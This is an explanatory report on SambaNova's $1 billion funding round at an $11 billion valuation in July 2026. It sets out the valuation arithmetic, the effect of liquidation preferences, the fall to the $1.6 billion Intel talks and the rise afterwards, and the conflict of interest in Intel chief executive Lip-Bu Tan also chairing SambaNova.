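# SambaNova's $1 billion funding round at an $11 billion valuation (July 2026)

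## What did SambaNova announce in July 2026, and what do the figures mean?

On 8 July 2026 SambaNova announced $1 billion of new investment at a valuation of $11 billion. Seven months earlier, Intel had been in talks to buy the company for about $1.6 billion. SambaNova is a private company in San Jose, California, that designs chips for running AI models. Rodrigo Liang, its chief executive, founded it in 2017 with Kunle Olukotun and Christopher Ré, who are professors at Stanford University. The company sells its chips inside complete server racks, which customers install in their own data centres, and runs a cloud service for customers who would rather not own the hardware. It calls its chip a Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit (RDU) to distinguish it from the graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly Nvidia's, on which most AI models run.

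SambaNova's market is inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer requests. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. It first reads the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill, and then writes the answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. Decode is usually the slow part for a long answer because the model has to finish one token before it can start the next. When SambaNova (2026) announced a collaboration with Oracle in October, it described decode as the stage that determines how fast AI agents respond, and it now sells its chips largely for that stage. In the racks that SambaNova (2026) is developing with the server maker Supermicro, Nvidia GPUs handle prefill and SambaNova's RDUs handle decode.

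SambaNova announced the round in July at RAISE, an AI conference in Paris, and called it its Series F (SambaNova, 2026). Startups letter their successive sales of new shares, so this one followed February's Series E, which raised a little over $350 million. General Atlantic, an investment firm that specialises in fast-growing private companies, led the round. A lead investor normally negotiates the price and main terms, and the others then decide whether to join on those terms, so the $11 billion valuation is primarily a figure that General Atlantic and SambaNova agreed on.

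SambaNova named fourteen other investors. It credited Seligman Ventures, T. Rowe Price and Capital Group with "significant investment". Seligman is a venture capital firm, and the other two are asset managers best known for their mutual funds. BlackRock, also an asset manager, invested through funds and accounts it manages for clients. Battery Ventures, Cambium Capital and Assam Ventures are venture investors. Vista Equity Partners is a private equity firm that had invested only in business software before it backed SambaNova in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *SambaNova is raising $350M+ from Intel-backed consortium* (2026). The Qatar Investment Authority is a sovereign wealth fund, and Intel Capital is the investment arm of the chipmaker Intel. A&E Investment, Kabila Capital, QFO Capital and Volantis are less well-known private investors. SambaNova did not disclose how much any of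 the fifteen invested.

At least ten of the round's investors already owned SambaNova shares. Most of the ten appear in the February announcement, available on Intel Capital's site as *SambaNova Unveils Fastest Chip for Agentic AI, Collaborates with Intel*, and BlackRock was on the list of backers that SambaNova published in 2021. An investor who bought in February gains on paper when the next round sets a high price, so its willingness to pay that price is weaker evidence of the company's value than a new investor's. General Atlantic and Capital Group appear to be new investors, and one of them led the round, which lends the valuation some support.

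SambaNova said it would use the money to expand capacity, develop its products and install more systems for businesses, service providers, governments that want AI under national control, and neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out computing power for AI). In an interview at the conference, reported in English in Deep News' *AI Chip Startup SambaNova Secures $1 Billion Funding*, Liang said the capital would speed up delivery of complete racks that customers urgently need. Neither account includes a breakdown of the planned spending. SambaNova had previously raised close to $1.5 billion in total, according to The Next Web's *SambaNova raises fresh funding at an $11bn valuation* (2026), so this round increased that total by about two thirds.

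### How much money, and whose

Funding rounds often close in stages. At the first close, the investors who are ready commit their money, and others may join later. SambaNova used the headline "First Close of $1 Billion Financing", which could mean either that investors had committed $1 billion by 8 July, with more to come, or that $1 billion was the target for the whole round and the first close had secured an unstated part of it.

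News outlets described the funding differently. In a Reuters report carried by CNA, SambaNova said it had raised $1 billion. Verdict instead reported the first close of a $1 billion round, as did Salivio (2026) in *SambaNova closes USD $1 billion round at USD $11bn*. Atlantic Bridge, a venture firm that owns shares in SambaNova, also described it as a first close in *SambaNova Raises $1B at $11B Valuation* (2026).

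The first reading is more likely, because SambaNova wrote in the opening sentence of its release that it had completed the first close of $1 billion "as part of a Series F round", which makes the $1 billion only part of the round. The best evidence against this reading is from June, when Newsquawk's *AI chip startup SambaNova is in talks to raise between USD 800mln* relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the company was seeking $800 million to $1 billion in all. If that was the plan, any further close would take the round above the top of the range. This is only a mild objection, since popular rounds can exceed their planned size.

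It is less clear whether a second close happened. Atlantic Bridge wrote on 8 July that it expected one "in the coming weeks" as more investors joined, but no announcement had surfaced by early December 2026. On 4 August, when SambaNova (2026) introduced a new vice chair, Mohsen Moazami, it still described the round by the $11 billion valuation from July. The only hint of extra money is a November listing by DefiLlama (2026), a data site that mostly follows cryptocurrency markets, which puts the round at $1.1 billion. The additional $100 million could be from a second close, or the $1.1 billion could be the maximum that the company authorised itself to sell, which may differ from what it sold. The listing is weak evidence because it gives no source and dates the round to 30 June, eight days before the announcement.

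Sources also disagree about whether JPMorgan Chase invested in the round. SiliconANGLE's *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round* (2026) lists the bank as a participant. SambaNova, the Reuters report, Verdict and Salivio present it only as a customer that will install SambaNova's systems in its own data centres. The bank's statement, from its infrastructure chief Darrin Alves, discusses deploying and testing the hardware and doesn't mention buying shares.

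SiliconANGLE very probably made a mistake in calling JPMorgan Chase, a SambaNova customer, an investor. It wrote that General Atlantic had "more than a dozen" co-investors, and SambaNova's list has fourteen without the bank. SambaNova would also have had good reason to advertise that JPMorgan Chase was both a customer and a shareholder. The same article has another error, giving the power draw of a 16-chip rack as about 20 watts, when SambaNova's figure is 20 kilowatts. However, SambaNova wrote that its investors "include" those it named, which leaves a small chance that the bank also invested.

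### What the $11 billion measures

The $11 billion is a post-money valuation: the price per share in the round multiplied by all the company's shares, including the new ones. Because it includes the shares that the new money bought, it includes the new money too. Take the money away and what remains is the pre-money valuation, the price that the investors put on the company as it stood before they paid:

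$11 billion − $1 billion = $10 billion

The new shares make up $1 billion of the $11 billion valuation, or about 9.1% of the company. The investors who bought them may together own more than that, since most also hold older shares. SambaNova has not published the share price or the number of shares, so outsiders can only calculate the stake from these two totals.

The apparent rise in SambaNova's valuation may only reflect whether the new money was counted. The Next Web described the $11 billion as up from the roughly $10 billion under discussion in late June. The earlier figure came from a report by The Information, when General Atlantic was already in talks to lead the round. Shopifreaks' *SambaNova, an Intel-backed AI chip startup, is set to raise* (2026) also covered that report. Neither Shopifreaks nor Newsquawk specified whether the $10 billion included the new money. If it did not,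 adding the $1 billion raised gives $11 billion, and the price did not change between the talks and the signing.

A second close at the same price per share would change these figures only slightly. Another $100 million would raise the post-money valuation to $11.1 billion and reduce the first investors' stake from 9.1% to 9.0%.

Investors paid $1 billion for one eleventh of SambaNova. The $11 billion valuation applies the same price per share to the other ten elevenths, though nobody bought them at that price in July.

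### Why the whole company might fetch less

That extrapolation can mislead because shares in American startups are seldom all alike. Founders and employees hold common shares, while new investors almost always receive preferred shares, which come with extra rights. The most important is the liquidation preference. When someone buys the company, holders of standard preferred shares can either take back what they originally paid, before the common shareholders get anything, or convert to common shares and take a proportional part of the sale price, whichever is larger.

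For example, a hypothetical company with 100 million common shares might sell 10 million new preferred shares to investors for $1 billion, or $100 each. Multiplying all 110 million shares by $100 would give a headline valuation of $11 billion.

The company then does badly and sells for $3 billion. If the new investors converted their shares, they would get one eleventh of that, about $273 million, so they take their $1 billion back instead. This leaves $2 billion for the 100 million common shares, or $20 each, compared with the $100 each that the headline valuation assumed.

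| Sale price of the invented company | Each new preferred share gets | Each common share gets | Each share would get if all were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 billion | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| $11 billion | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| $6 billion | $100 | $50 | $54.55 |
| $3 billion | $100 | $20 | $27.27 |
| $1 billion | $100 | $0 | $9.09 |

If SambaNova is sold for between $1 billion and $11 billion, the new investors get exactly their money back, and the common shareholders bear the entire drop from the $11 billion valuation. Above $11 billion, the liquidation preference no longer matters because the new investors get more by converting to common shares.

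An investor can therefore rationally agree to an $11 billion valuation while expecting the company to be worth less. Suppose the new investors in the example think the company is equally likely to sell for $3 billion or $16.5 billion, an average of $9.75 billion. They would collect $1 billion from the lower sale and $1.5 billion from the higher one, an average of $1.25 billion. That is a 25% profit on the $1 billion they paid, before allowing for the wait. On the same odds, a common share is worth $85 on average. The $100 the investors paid for each of their shares bought both a stake in the company and insurance against a bad sale. The $11 billion valuation applies that $100 price to all 110 million shares, although only 10 million carry the insurance.

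SambaNova's case is more complicated because it has sold shares to investors many times since 2017. If all those rounds also carried a standard preference, investors are entitled to get back roughly $2.5 billion, made up of nearly $1.5 billion from before July and the new $1 billion. In a $3 billion sale, as much as $2.5 billion could go to investors first, leaving perhaps $500 million for founders, employees and other common shareholders. Common shareholders would probably get somewhat more than that, because some of the earliest investors paid so little per share that they would do better to convert to common stock.

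### How large the gap tends to be

The best-known attempt to measure this gap is *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), by the finance researchers Will Gornall of the University of British Columbia and Ilya Strebulaev of Stanford. They studied 135 American "unicorns", private companies with headline valuations above $1 billion, and took the terms of each company's shares from its legal filings. They then modelled the prices at which each company might be sold or go public, and calculated what every class of share would receive at each price. From this they estimated the company's fair value, which is the total value at which the newest shares would be worth exactly what their buyers had paid.

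The headline valuation was on average 48% above that estimate, and for 14 of the companies it was more than double. Common shares alone were 56% overvalued. After Gornall and Strebulaev corrected for the terms, 65 of the 135 companies lost their unicorn status.

Much of the variation came from rights stronger than the basic preference. The latest investors would be repaid before all others in 30% of the companies, could veto a stock market listing at a low price in 24%, and were guaranteed a minimum return if the company listed in 15%. The payments company Square gave such a guarantee in 2014, when it sold shares at $15.46 each for a headline valuation of about $6 billion. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated its fair value at the time at about $2.2 billion. Square went public a year later at $9 a share and had to give the 2014 investors extra shares to meet the guarantee.

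If SambaNova were exactly average for that sample, its $11 billion valuation would correspond to a fair value of about $7.4 billion ($11 billion divided by 1.48). This is only an illustration, because the range across the 135 companies was wide and SambaNova's place in it depends on terms the company has not published. DefiLlama gives its own estimate of $6.02 billion as of 12 November, but it provides no method with the figure, so the estimate is not a reliable check on this calculation.

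Two features of the study matter for anyone who wants to apply it here. Gornall and Strebulaev take it for granted that the newest investors paid a fair price for their own shares. Their correction removes the distortion that comes from treating unequal shares as equal, and it would not detect a case in which General Atlantic and the others had simply been carried away by enthusiasm for AI chips. (Nor would it detect a bargain.)

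The size of the gap also depends on how the investors eventually exit. Preferred shares usually convert into common shares when a company lists on a stock exchange, and the liquidation preference then disappears. Liang said in July that SambaNova was seriously planning a listing in 2027, preferably in the United States. If it lists above the price of this round, the new investors' protections will have been worth nothing, and the headline valuation will have done no harm. The protections matter if SambaNova sells itself for less than $11 billion, or if it lists below the July price after making its investors a promise like Square's.

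### The terms SambaNova has not published

SambaNova has not stated what class of share it sold in July. Preferred shares are by far the most likely, and DefiLlama's name for the round, "Series F Voting", looks like the title of a preferred class. It is also not public whether the new investors are entitled to their money back once or to some multiple of it, or whether they rank ahead of earlier investors. In the hypothetical $3 billion sale, a right to twice the purchase price would cut what each common share gets from $20 to $10. Some preferred shares are also "participating", meaning that the holder gets the money back and then shares in the remainder. That would cut the $20 to about $18. It is also unknown whether the investors have any guarantee or veto tied to a listing.

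The price per share and the amount each investor contributed are also missing. Reuters asked SambaNova about the size of Intel's current stake and how much Intel had put into this round, but the company did not immediately respond. American startups also commission regular appraisals of their common shares for tax purposes, so that they can grant stock options to staff. SambaNova's latest appraisal would show what its valuers think a share without the protections is worth, but companies rarely release these appraisals.

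Some of this information is public. An American company sets out the rights of its preferred shares in a charter filed with the state where it is incorporated, and Gornall and Strebulaev took their data from such charters. The July press coverage does not quote SambaNova's charter. Mutual funds also have to disclose their holdings regularly, so if T. Rowe Price or Capital Group placed the shares in such funds, the filings should show how the funds value them. A listing in the United States would reveal most of the rest, since the prospectus would have to describe each class of share and how it converts.

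## How did SambaNova's price go from $5 billion to $1.6 billion to $11 billion?

SambaNova published no valuation between April 2021 and July 2026. The last figure it disclosed before the new round was $5.1 billion in 2021, according to *SambaNova Systems*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. The valuations in between come from press reports, mostly with unnamed sources, or from calculations based on Intel's shareholding. In the table, "reported" means that a news outlet published the figure without the company's confirmation.

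| Date | Event | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Series D, led by SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 | $676 million (announced) | Above $5 billion (announced) |
| April 2025 | Layoffs and a turn from training to inference | – | – |
| October 2025 | Fundraising stalls and SambaNova looks for a buyer | – | Below $5 billion (reported) |
| December 2025 | Intel close to buying the company | – | About $1.6 billion including debt (reported) |
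| January 2026 | Intel talks stall and SambaNova seeks investors | $300–500 million sought (reported) | – |
| February 2026 | Series E, led by Vista and Cambium | Over $350 million (announced) | About $2 billion (reported); $0.8 billion or $1.7 billion (inferred) |
| Late June 2026 | Series F under negotiation | $800 million to $1 billion (reported) | About $10 billion (reported) |
| 8 July 2026 | Series F, first close | $1 billion (announced) | $11 billion post-money (announced) |

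### From $5 billion to a search for a buyer

SambaNova raised $150 million in April 2019, according to the company profile site TexAu, and $250 million in February 2020 in a round that BlackRock led, according to Benzinga's *BlackRock Leads $250M Funding In AI Computing Startup*. In April 2021 it raised $676 million, more than in all its earlier rounds combined. Vision Fund 2, a very large technology fund run by Japan's SoftBank, led that round, and Singapore's state investors Temasek and GIC joined. The round's investors bought about 13% of the company at a valuation of just over $5 billion.

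SambaNova had come out of secrecy only four months before these investors bought in. It sold systems for training AI models as well as running them, and for data analytics and scientific computing. Its main product was a subscription service, pitched to organisations that wanted AI without building the infrastructure themselves.

Four years later SambaNova gave up on training. XPU.pub's *SambaNova Retreats from Training, Bets on Inference Services* (2025) relayed a report by the trade publication EE Times that the company was cutting 15% of its staff and would concentrate on inference as a cloud service. SambaNova would no longer have to maintain the large body of software that training needs, and customers could try its unfamiliar chip without buying one. But the company would now be competing for only part of the market that its 2021 investors had counted on.

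The layoffs included 77 people in California, according to Reuters' *Intel looks to put millions more into SambaNova startup* (2026), and around the same time the company explored raising money or selling itself at a lower valuation. By October it was looking for a buyer because it had struggled to complete a fundraising, according to CRN's *Intel Looking To Acquire Startup AI Chip Developer SambaNova*, which cited The Information's *AI Chip Startup SambaNova Explores Sale After Stalled Fundraising*. On 30 October, Bloomberg's *Intel Is Said to Be in Talks to Buy Chip Startup SambaNova* (2025) named Intel as one potential buyer, in preliminary talks at a price likely to be below the 2021 valuation.

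The $1.6 billion figure dates from 12 December, when Bloomberg's *Intel Is Said to Near $1.6 Billion Deal for Chip Firm SambaNova* (2025) described Intel's takeover talks as advanced and a deal as possible within a month. The same unnamed sources said that SambaNova had also signed term sheets (short outlines of a deal, agreed before the binding contract is written) with financial investors. According to Bloomberg's *SambaNova Said to Seek Funding After Intel Takeover Talks Stall* (2026), the Intel talks had stalled by 21 January and SambaNova was asking other technology companies and chipmakers for $300 million to $500 million.

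Nobody has explained publicly why the sale failed. Liang later attributed the decision to stay independent to the company's momentum, Fintool reported in February. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that SambaNova was unlikely to have accepted a third of its 2021 valuation, and that it was unclear whether Intel had made an offer. Reuters' later review makes that account doubtful, because it found that the two companies had signed a non-binding term sheet for the acquisition late in 2025. SambaNova was evidently willing to consider a sale. Reuters could not determine why the deal collapsed and did not report the price on the term sheet. The $1.6 billion is therefore a price under discussion that no buyer paid.

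### Why $1.6 billion and $11 billion measure different things

A takeover price that includes debt is the payment to shareholders plus the loans the buyer inherits. Bankers call this the enterprise value and usually subtract the company's cash, since the buyer gets that too. A post-money valuation counts only the shares, not the debt, and includes the money raised in the round.

Bloomberg did not report how much debt SambaNova had. If it was $200 million, Intel's $1.6 billion would have left $1.4 billion for the shares. If SambaNova had instead sold $1 billion of new shares at the same price per share, its post-money valuation would have been $2.4 billion, even though nobody's opinion of the business had changed.

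It is fairer to compare December's $1.6 billion with July's pre-money valuation of $10 billion, which excludes the $1 billion raised. The price then rose about sixfold, while using the $11 billion figure makes the rise nearly sevenfold. A full comparison would also add SambaNova's debts in July and subtract the cash it already held, but neither figure is public.

A sale would also have divided the money differently than a headline valuation implies. By late 2025 investors had put more than $1 billion into SambaNova. If they all held standard liquidation preferences, they could have claimed roughly $1.1 billion of the $1.4 billion in the example before founders and staff received anything. SoftBank and the other 2021 investors could then have recovered their money in full at less than a third of the valuation at which they had invested. That may be one reason a sale at such a low price was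 worth discussing, though it depends on the terms of their shares.

### What the Series E investors paid

SambaNova announced the Series E on 24 February 2026 and described it as oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more money than it would accept. SiliconANGLE (2026) had relayed on 6 February that Reuters' sources expected Intel to invest up to $150 million, but Intel invested $35 million.

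The company did not announce a valuation. The Next Web later wrote, without giving a source, that SambaNova had been worth about $2 billion earlier in the year. Shopifreaks, summarising The Information's June report, described $10 billion as roughly five times what the company had been worth four months before, which also implies about $2 billion. Both accounts may well come from the same report, so together they are not much stronger evidence than one alone.

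Reuters found in corporate records that Intel owned 6.8% of SambaNova in 2025 and 8.2% after February's investment, and that it planned to invest another $15 million to raise its stake to 9%. The price and size of that additional stake provide a separate check on SambaNova's valuation.

Take the $15 million first, and call the post-money valuation V, in millions of dollars. Intel's existing 8.2% is a share of the company before the new money, V − 15. Adding the $15 million of new shares should give 9% of the total:

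0.082 × (V − 15) + 15 = 0.09 × V

V ≈ 1,720

That is about $1.7 billion, fairly close to the press figure. The February investment needs one adjustment, because other investors were buying too. The round brought in $350 million in all, and the new shares diluted Intel's old 6.8%:

0.068 × (V − 350) + 35 = 0.082 × V

V = 800

The second answer, $0.8 billion, is less than half the first, so they cannot both be right if Intel paid a similar price per share each time.

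Rounding could explain some of the gap, because the first estimate depends on a difference of only 0.8 percentage points. If Reuters' "9%" means 9.0%, the true valuation could be between $1.5 billion and $2.0 billion. If Reuters rounded to the nearest whole per cent, the range is $1.0 billion to $5.5 billion, which is too wide to be much use. Rounding hardly changes the second estimate, which stays between $0.76 billion and $0.85 billion.

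The more likely problem with the second estimate is its assumption that the $35 million accounts for the whole increase in Intel's stake. Reuters wrote that the money raised the stake "along with other financing", without elaborating. Startups often borrow through convertible notes, loans that turn into shares at the next funding round. Early investors may also hold anti-dilution rights, which entitle them to extra shares if the company later sells stock for less than they paid. Intel had been a shareholder since before 2020, and Series E shares almost certainly sold for less than those in the 2021 round, so either mechanism could have given Intel shares beyond those it bought for $35 million.

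Intel would not have needed many extra shares to reach 8.2%. At a valuation of $2 billion, the $35 million alone would have left it with about 7.4%, and extra shares worth about $18 million would have made up the difference.

The Series E valuation is much more likely to have been $1.7 billion to $2 billion than about $800 million, although unknown share issues could also pull the first estimate down. If Intel's $15 million was part of a $100 million sale to several investors, its old stake would have shrunk more and the same arithmetic would give a valuation of $850 million. The two estimates would then agree at the low end. But at $800 million, the Series E investors would have received 44% of the company for $350 million, only weeks after Intel had discussed buying all of it for twice that valuation. SambaNova had more offers than it could accept, so it would have had little reason to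 sell at that price.

If so, SambaNova's price barely changed between December and February, though the Series E kept the company independent. Subtracting the $350 million of new cash from a valuation of $1.7 billion to $2 billion leaves roughly $1.35 billion to $1.65 billion, which is close to Intel's price.

On 25 June, *SambaNova targets US$10B valuation as demand rises for cheaper AI inference* (Hess, 2026) cited Lip-Bu Tan, SambaNova's chair and Intel's chief executive, as the source for the size of the coming round. Two weeks later the company announced the $11 billion valuation. Each share bought in the Series E at a $2 billion valuation had become worth about five times as much, because the new round's $10 billion pre-money valuation covers the shares that existed after February.

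SambaNova's valuation roughly doubled from $5.1 billion in 2021 to $11 billion in July 2026, but the 2021 investors' shares gained less because part of the increase was new money and the Series E had added more shares. If the Series E was at a $2 billion valuation, a 2021 share was worth about 1.6 times its purchase price by July 2026, before allowing for staff options and any anti-dilution adjustments.

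### What changed between December and July

Any explanation for the rise has to account for it happening within four months, from late February to late June. It may have taken even less time. At the end of March, Intel was planning its extra $15 million investment, which suggests the price was still around $1.7 billion then, although Intel could have agreed to that price in February.

The timing of the new chip, the SN50, fits this period poorly. SambaNova unveiled it on the same day as the Series E, so the investors in that round knew about it when they agreed to pay about $2 billion. Intel presumably knew about it in December, because its chief executive chaired SambaNova's board. The chip also did not reach the market in the meantime. In February, Bloomberg's *Intel-Backed SambaNova Raises Cash, Touts SoftBank Chip Contract* (2026) reported that shipments would begin later in the year.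 On 9 July, Darth Sahara's *«ИИ-единорог» SambaNova привлёк $1 млрд в первом закрытии раунда серии F* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, still put deliveries in the second half of 2026. General Atlantic may still have seen private test results that made it more confident in the SN50, since an investor putting in this much would normally ask for them.

The evidence on customers is mixed. SambaNova said in February that it had record bookings and revenue in 2025, so it was discussing a sale to Intel at $1.6 billion during its best year so far. It announced its first SN50 customer, SoftBank Group's Japanese telecoms company SoftBank Corp., in the same announcement as the Series E. The contract extended an existing relationship, because SoftBank Corp. already hosted SambaNova's cloud service.

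Two later deals came between the rounds or close to the second. In April, TEPCO Systems, the IT arm of Tokyo's electricity company, agreed to use SambaNova's systems and distribute them in Japan, according to Verdict. JPMorgan Chase's decision to install SambaNova's systems became public only with the July round, but General Atlantic probably knew of it while negotiating. Having a large bank as a customer would help SambaNova win other customers. SambaNova has not disclosed the value of either deal, so it is hard to say how much of an $8 billion increase they could justify. The collaboration with Oracle came in October, too late to affect the price.

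Of the possible explanations, investors' appetite for AI chip companies best fits the timing of the jump in SambaNova's valuation. Shopifreaks placed the June negotiations amid a frenzy of financing for such companies. The Next Web attributed the jump to investors racing to back alternatives to Nvidia, and noted that the same demand had lifted other inference startups. General Atlantic's co-president, Martín Escobari, made a similar argument in Verdict's *SambaNova reaches $11bn valuation in $1bn Series F close*, saying that demand for inference was growing "well ahead of supply". These explanations come from journalists and an investor in the company, who offered no measurements to support them.

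Some investors were interested before the price fell to $1.6 billion, which is the main difficulty for this explanation. In Bloomberg's *AI Chip Startup SambaNova Is Receiving Investment Interest* (12 November 2025), Liang said that investors had been approaching the company for months. He was trying to sell either shares or the whole company, so he had good reason to exaggerate demand, and The Information had just reported that a fundraising had stalled. But the term sheets that Bloomberg described in December suggest that the interest was real.

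SambaNova's bargaining position had also improved. In December, its attempt to raise money had failed and Intel was the only publicly known potential buyer. By June, SambaNova had raised $350 million and could wait for a better offer. Sellers short of cash usually get lower prices, so the December figure may have been less than investors would have paid if the company had been under less pressure. Some of the rise to $11 billion may be a recovery from that low price.

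## What part does Intel play, and is there a conflict of interest?

Intel owns part of SambaNova, supplies processors for its systems and helps to sell them. Lip-Bu Tan runs Intel and chairs SambaNova's board, and at last count venture funds linked to him owned more of SambaNova than Intel did. That is a conflict of interest by any ordinary definition. Intel reports its SambaNova investments as related-party transactions, meaning deals in which one of its leaders may have a personal stake. The dispute is over whether Intel has handled the conflict well enough.

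### Intel's shares

Intel's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, is the most detailed source on the shareholding. Its list of related-party deals refers to SambaNova as "Company D". Reuters' *Intel looks to put millions more into SambaNova startup chaired by CEO* (2026) identified Company D as SambaNova by comparing the filing with public announcements.

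| Stage | New money from Intel | New money from funds linked to Tan | Intel's stake | Stake of funds linked to Tan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, before the Series E | $10 million | $10 million | 6.8% | 10.9% |
| February 2026, after the Series E | $35 million | $5 million | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| After Intel's planned top-up | $15 million | – | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| July 2026, if neither had bought more | – | – | 8.2% (calculated) | 8.9% (calculated) |

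The October money explains why Intel's stake grew by more in February than $35 million could buy. Intel had paid the $10 million under a SAFE, a "simple agreement for future equity", in which an investor pays now and receives shares at the next funding round. Those shares arrived with the Series E, so Intel received at least $45 million of stock. With V again standing for the post-money valuation in millions of dollars, and assuming that the $350 million round included the converted SAFEs:

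0.068 × (V − 350) + 45 = 0.082 × V

V ≈ 1,510

That is about $1.5 billion, compared with $0.8 billion without the SAFE. The same calculation for the funds linked to Tan gives $2.1 billion. SAFE investors often get their shares at a discount of around 20%, which would change the two estimates to $1.7 billion and $1.9 billion. A Series E valuation below $1 billion now looks very unlikely.

American authorities cleared an Intel investment in SambaNova in a disclosure dated 1 May. Verdict and the Reuters report on CNA both connect the clearance with the $35 million, but Intel had already received those shares in February. Only the extra $15 million was still waiting for regulatory approval in March, so the clearance was very probably for that. (American merger rules count everything the buyer would own afterwards, which is how such a small purchase can need approval.)

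Clearance allowed the purchase but does not prove that it happened. In June, 董's *英特尔背书，AI芯片新秀SambaNova估值或达百亿，四个月内暴涨五倍* cited a report by The Information that Intel held about 9% of SambaNova. This suggests that the $15 million purchase went through, unless The Information was repeating the planned figure.

If Intel had 9.0% before the July round and bought nothing in it, the new shares would have diluted its stake by one eleventh:

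9.0% × 10/11 ≈ 8.2%

8.2% × $11 billion ≈ $0.9 billion

Without the $15 million purchase, Intel's stake would have been about 7.5%, worth $0.8 billion. The actual stake is higher because Intel Capital invested an undisclosed amount in July. Each $100 million invested would have added about 0.9 percentage points.

The $60 million Intel committed between October 2025 and spring 2026 bought shares worth roughly $300 million to $350 million at the July price. That is a paper value, and it doesn't account for differences between share classes.

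### The commercial partnership

Intel and SambaNova announced a multi-year partnership on the day of the Series E. They agreed to jointly sell and market SambaNova's systems through Intel's business, cloud and partner channels, according to the release on Intel Capital's site. SambaNova gets access to Intel's much larger sales organisation. Intel gets an AI system to offer while it rebuilds its own range of data-centre GPUs, having hired a new chief architect for them only in January, as reported in CRN's *Intel Inks ‘Multiyear’ AI Inference Deal With SambaNova After Acquisition Talks End*.

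On 8 April, SambaNova (2026) said it had signed an agreement to standardise on Intel's Xeon 6 as its host processor. A host processor is the general-purpose chip in a server that runs the ordinary software and passes work to the specialised AI chips. Intel therefore makes a sale with each system built this way.

Intel (2026) also described Xeon 6 as an "action" processor. An AI agent that writes software has to compile and run it, look things up in databases and call other programs, all of which it does on ordinary processors. The companies claim that Xeon 6 compiles code over 50% faster than server processors based on the rival Arm design. That figure doesn't show how well SambaNova's chip performs.

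The April design used GPUs for prefill, RDUs for decode and Xeons for the rest, and the companies promised it for the second half of 2026. In November, at the Supercomputing 2026 conference, they demonstrated a version in which Intel also supplied the GPUs. *Intel and SambaNova split inference workloads* (Peddie, 2026) describes standard Ethernet connecting Intel's D-Series GPUs to SambaNova's SN50 chips. The companies are aiming this version at customers who want more inference capacity in existing air-cooled data centres.

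A demonstration is still some way from a product that customers use, and there are no public figures for how much Intel's sales staff have sold for SambaNova. The partnership also isn't exclusive. The Supermicro racks that SambaNova announced two weeks before the conference use Nvidia's GPUs. According to 董, Vista is also planning a cloud company that would combine Intel's processors and SambaNova's RDUs with Nvidia GPUs. Intel's place as the host processor supplier looks fairly secure, but its GPUs will have to compete with Nvidia's even inside SambaNova's own systems.

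### Tan's two positions

Tan founded the venture capital firm Walden International in 1987 and later spent 12 years as chief executive of Cadence, which makes chip-design software. He has chaired SambaNova's board since November 2017. Walden co-led the startup's $56 million Series A in 2018, according to Reuters' *Intel pursued deals that boosted CEO Lip-Bu Tan's fortune, sources say* (2025). Tan became SambaNova's executive chairman in 2024 in the hope of speeding up the company's growth. Intel made him its chief executive in March 2025, partly because of his connections as an investor.

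Tan was very probably still both Intel's chief executive and SambaNova's executive chairman in December 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), a column of 2 December, calls him Intel's chief executive. The latest dated source to call him SambaNova's executive chairman is Hess, on 25 June. SambaNova appointed a vice chair in August, but no report that Tan had stepped down had surfaced by early December.

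Tan has mixed the two jobs in public. At a chip conference in October 2025, he gave a speech for Intel with slides promoting companies in his own portfolio, including SambaNova. 董 wrote that Tan was also the first to disclose SambaNova's coming round, at an event in June 2026.

### The objection

Two corporate governance experts told Reuters in December 2025 that Tan's dealmaking raised concerns. Intel's money can increase the value of startups that its chief executive partly owns, so he may gain from a deal that is bad for Intel's other shareholders.

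The two stakes are very unequal. Tan held about 1.2 million Intel shares in the spring of 2026, or roughly 0.02% of the company. If Intel had bought SambaNova in late 2025 and overpaid by $100 million, the funds linked to Tan would have received about $11 million of the excess, assuming SambaNova's shareholders split it in proportion to their holdings. Tan's share of the cost as an Intel shareholder would have been about $24,000. The true gap is narrower, because venture funds mostly invest other people's money and Tan also has Intel stock awards not counted here, but it is probably still large.

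Intel's interest in a startup can benefit Tan even if Intel doesn't buy it. In 2025 he proposed that Intel buy Rivos, another chip startup he chaired, and the board told him he had a conflict of interest. After Meta made an offer, Intel bid anyway, and Meta then raised its offer. Some of Reuters' sources said the final package was worth around $4 billion, about twice the valuation Rivos had been seeking from investors.

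Tan also pitched SambaNova to Intel's board, three people told Reuters. It is hard to show that he was steering Intel towards a bad price. Bankers had valued SambaNova at $2 billion to $3 billion, more than the roughly $1.6 billion under discussion, although few investors were willing to invest at the time. Outside firms led both of the 2026 rounds, which makes it less likely that Intel overpaid for new shares.

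The October 2025 SAFE is more awkward for Intel. SambaNova was short of cash, and Reuters reported that some existing investors had put in money to tide it over, which was very likely the same financing. Intel was therefore helping to keep SambaNova in business when its own chief executive's funds had a lot to lose if the company failed. In Tan's favour, those funds also put in $10 million, the same as Intel, so they shared the risk.

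### Intel's safeguards

After Tan's arrival, Intel required him to recuse himself from investment decisions from which he might benefit, two people told Reuters. When he has a conflict, he cannot attend or vote at meetings where Intel's board or Intel Capital's investment committee makes the decision. An Intel spokesperson confirmed that Tan stayed out of discussions about the SambaNova partnership, according to Techstrong.it. Lahiri (2026) wrote in *Intel CEO Bets On SambaNova Partnership To Challenge Nvidia's AI Dominance* that Tan was overseeing Intel's part in the Series E, but that was probably loose wording in a summary of a CNBC report. The spokesperson's account is better evidence about the partnership talks, though it doesn't directly cover the investment.

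Recusing himself from a decision doesn't prevent Tan from suggesting the deal, as he did with SambaNova. The investment committee has only two members, Tan and Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner. When Tan recuses himself, Zinsner, who reports to him, decides alone. Two of Reuters' sources said some Intel staff had felt obliged to explore deals with Tan's companies to win his support.

The stronger safeguard is Intel's Audit Committee, made up of independent directors, which reviewed and approved each SambaNova investment that Intel disclosed in March. Under Intel's policy, the committee may consider whether an unconnected party could have got similar terms, but Intel did not publish the committee's reasoning. The SambaNova entry in the March disclosure covers only share purchases. It does not mention the sales partnership, which may end up affecting SambaNova's value more than Intel's $60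 million.

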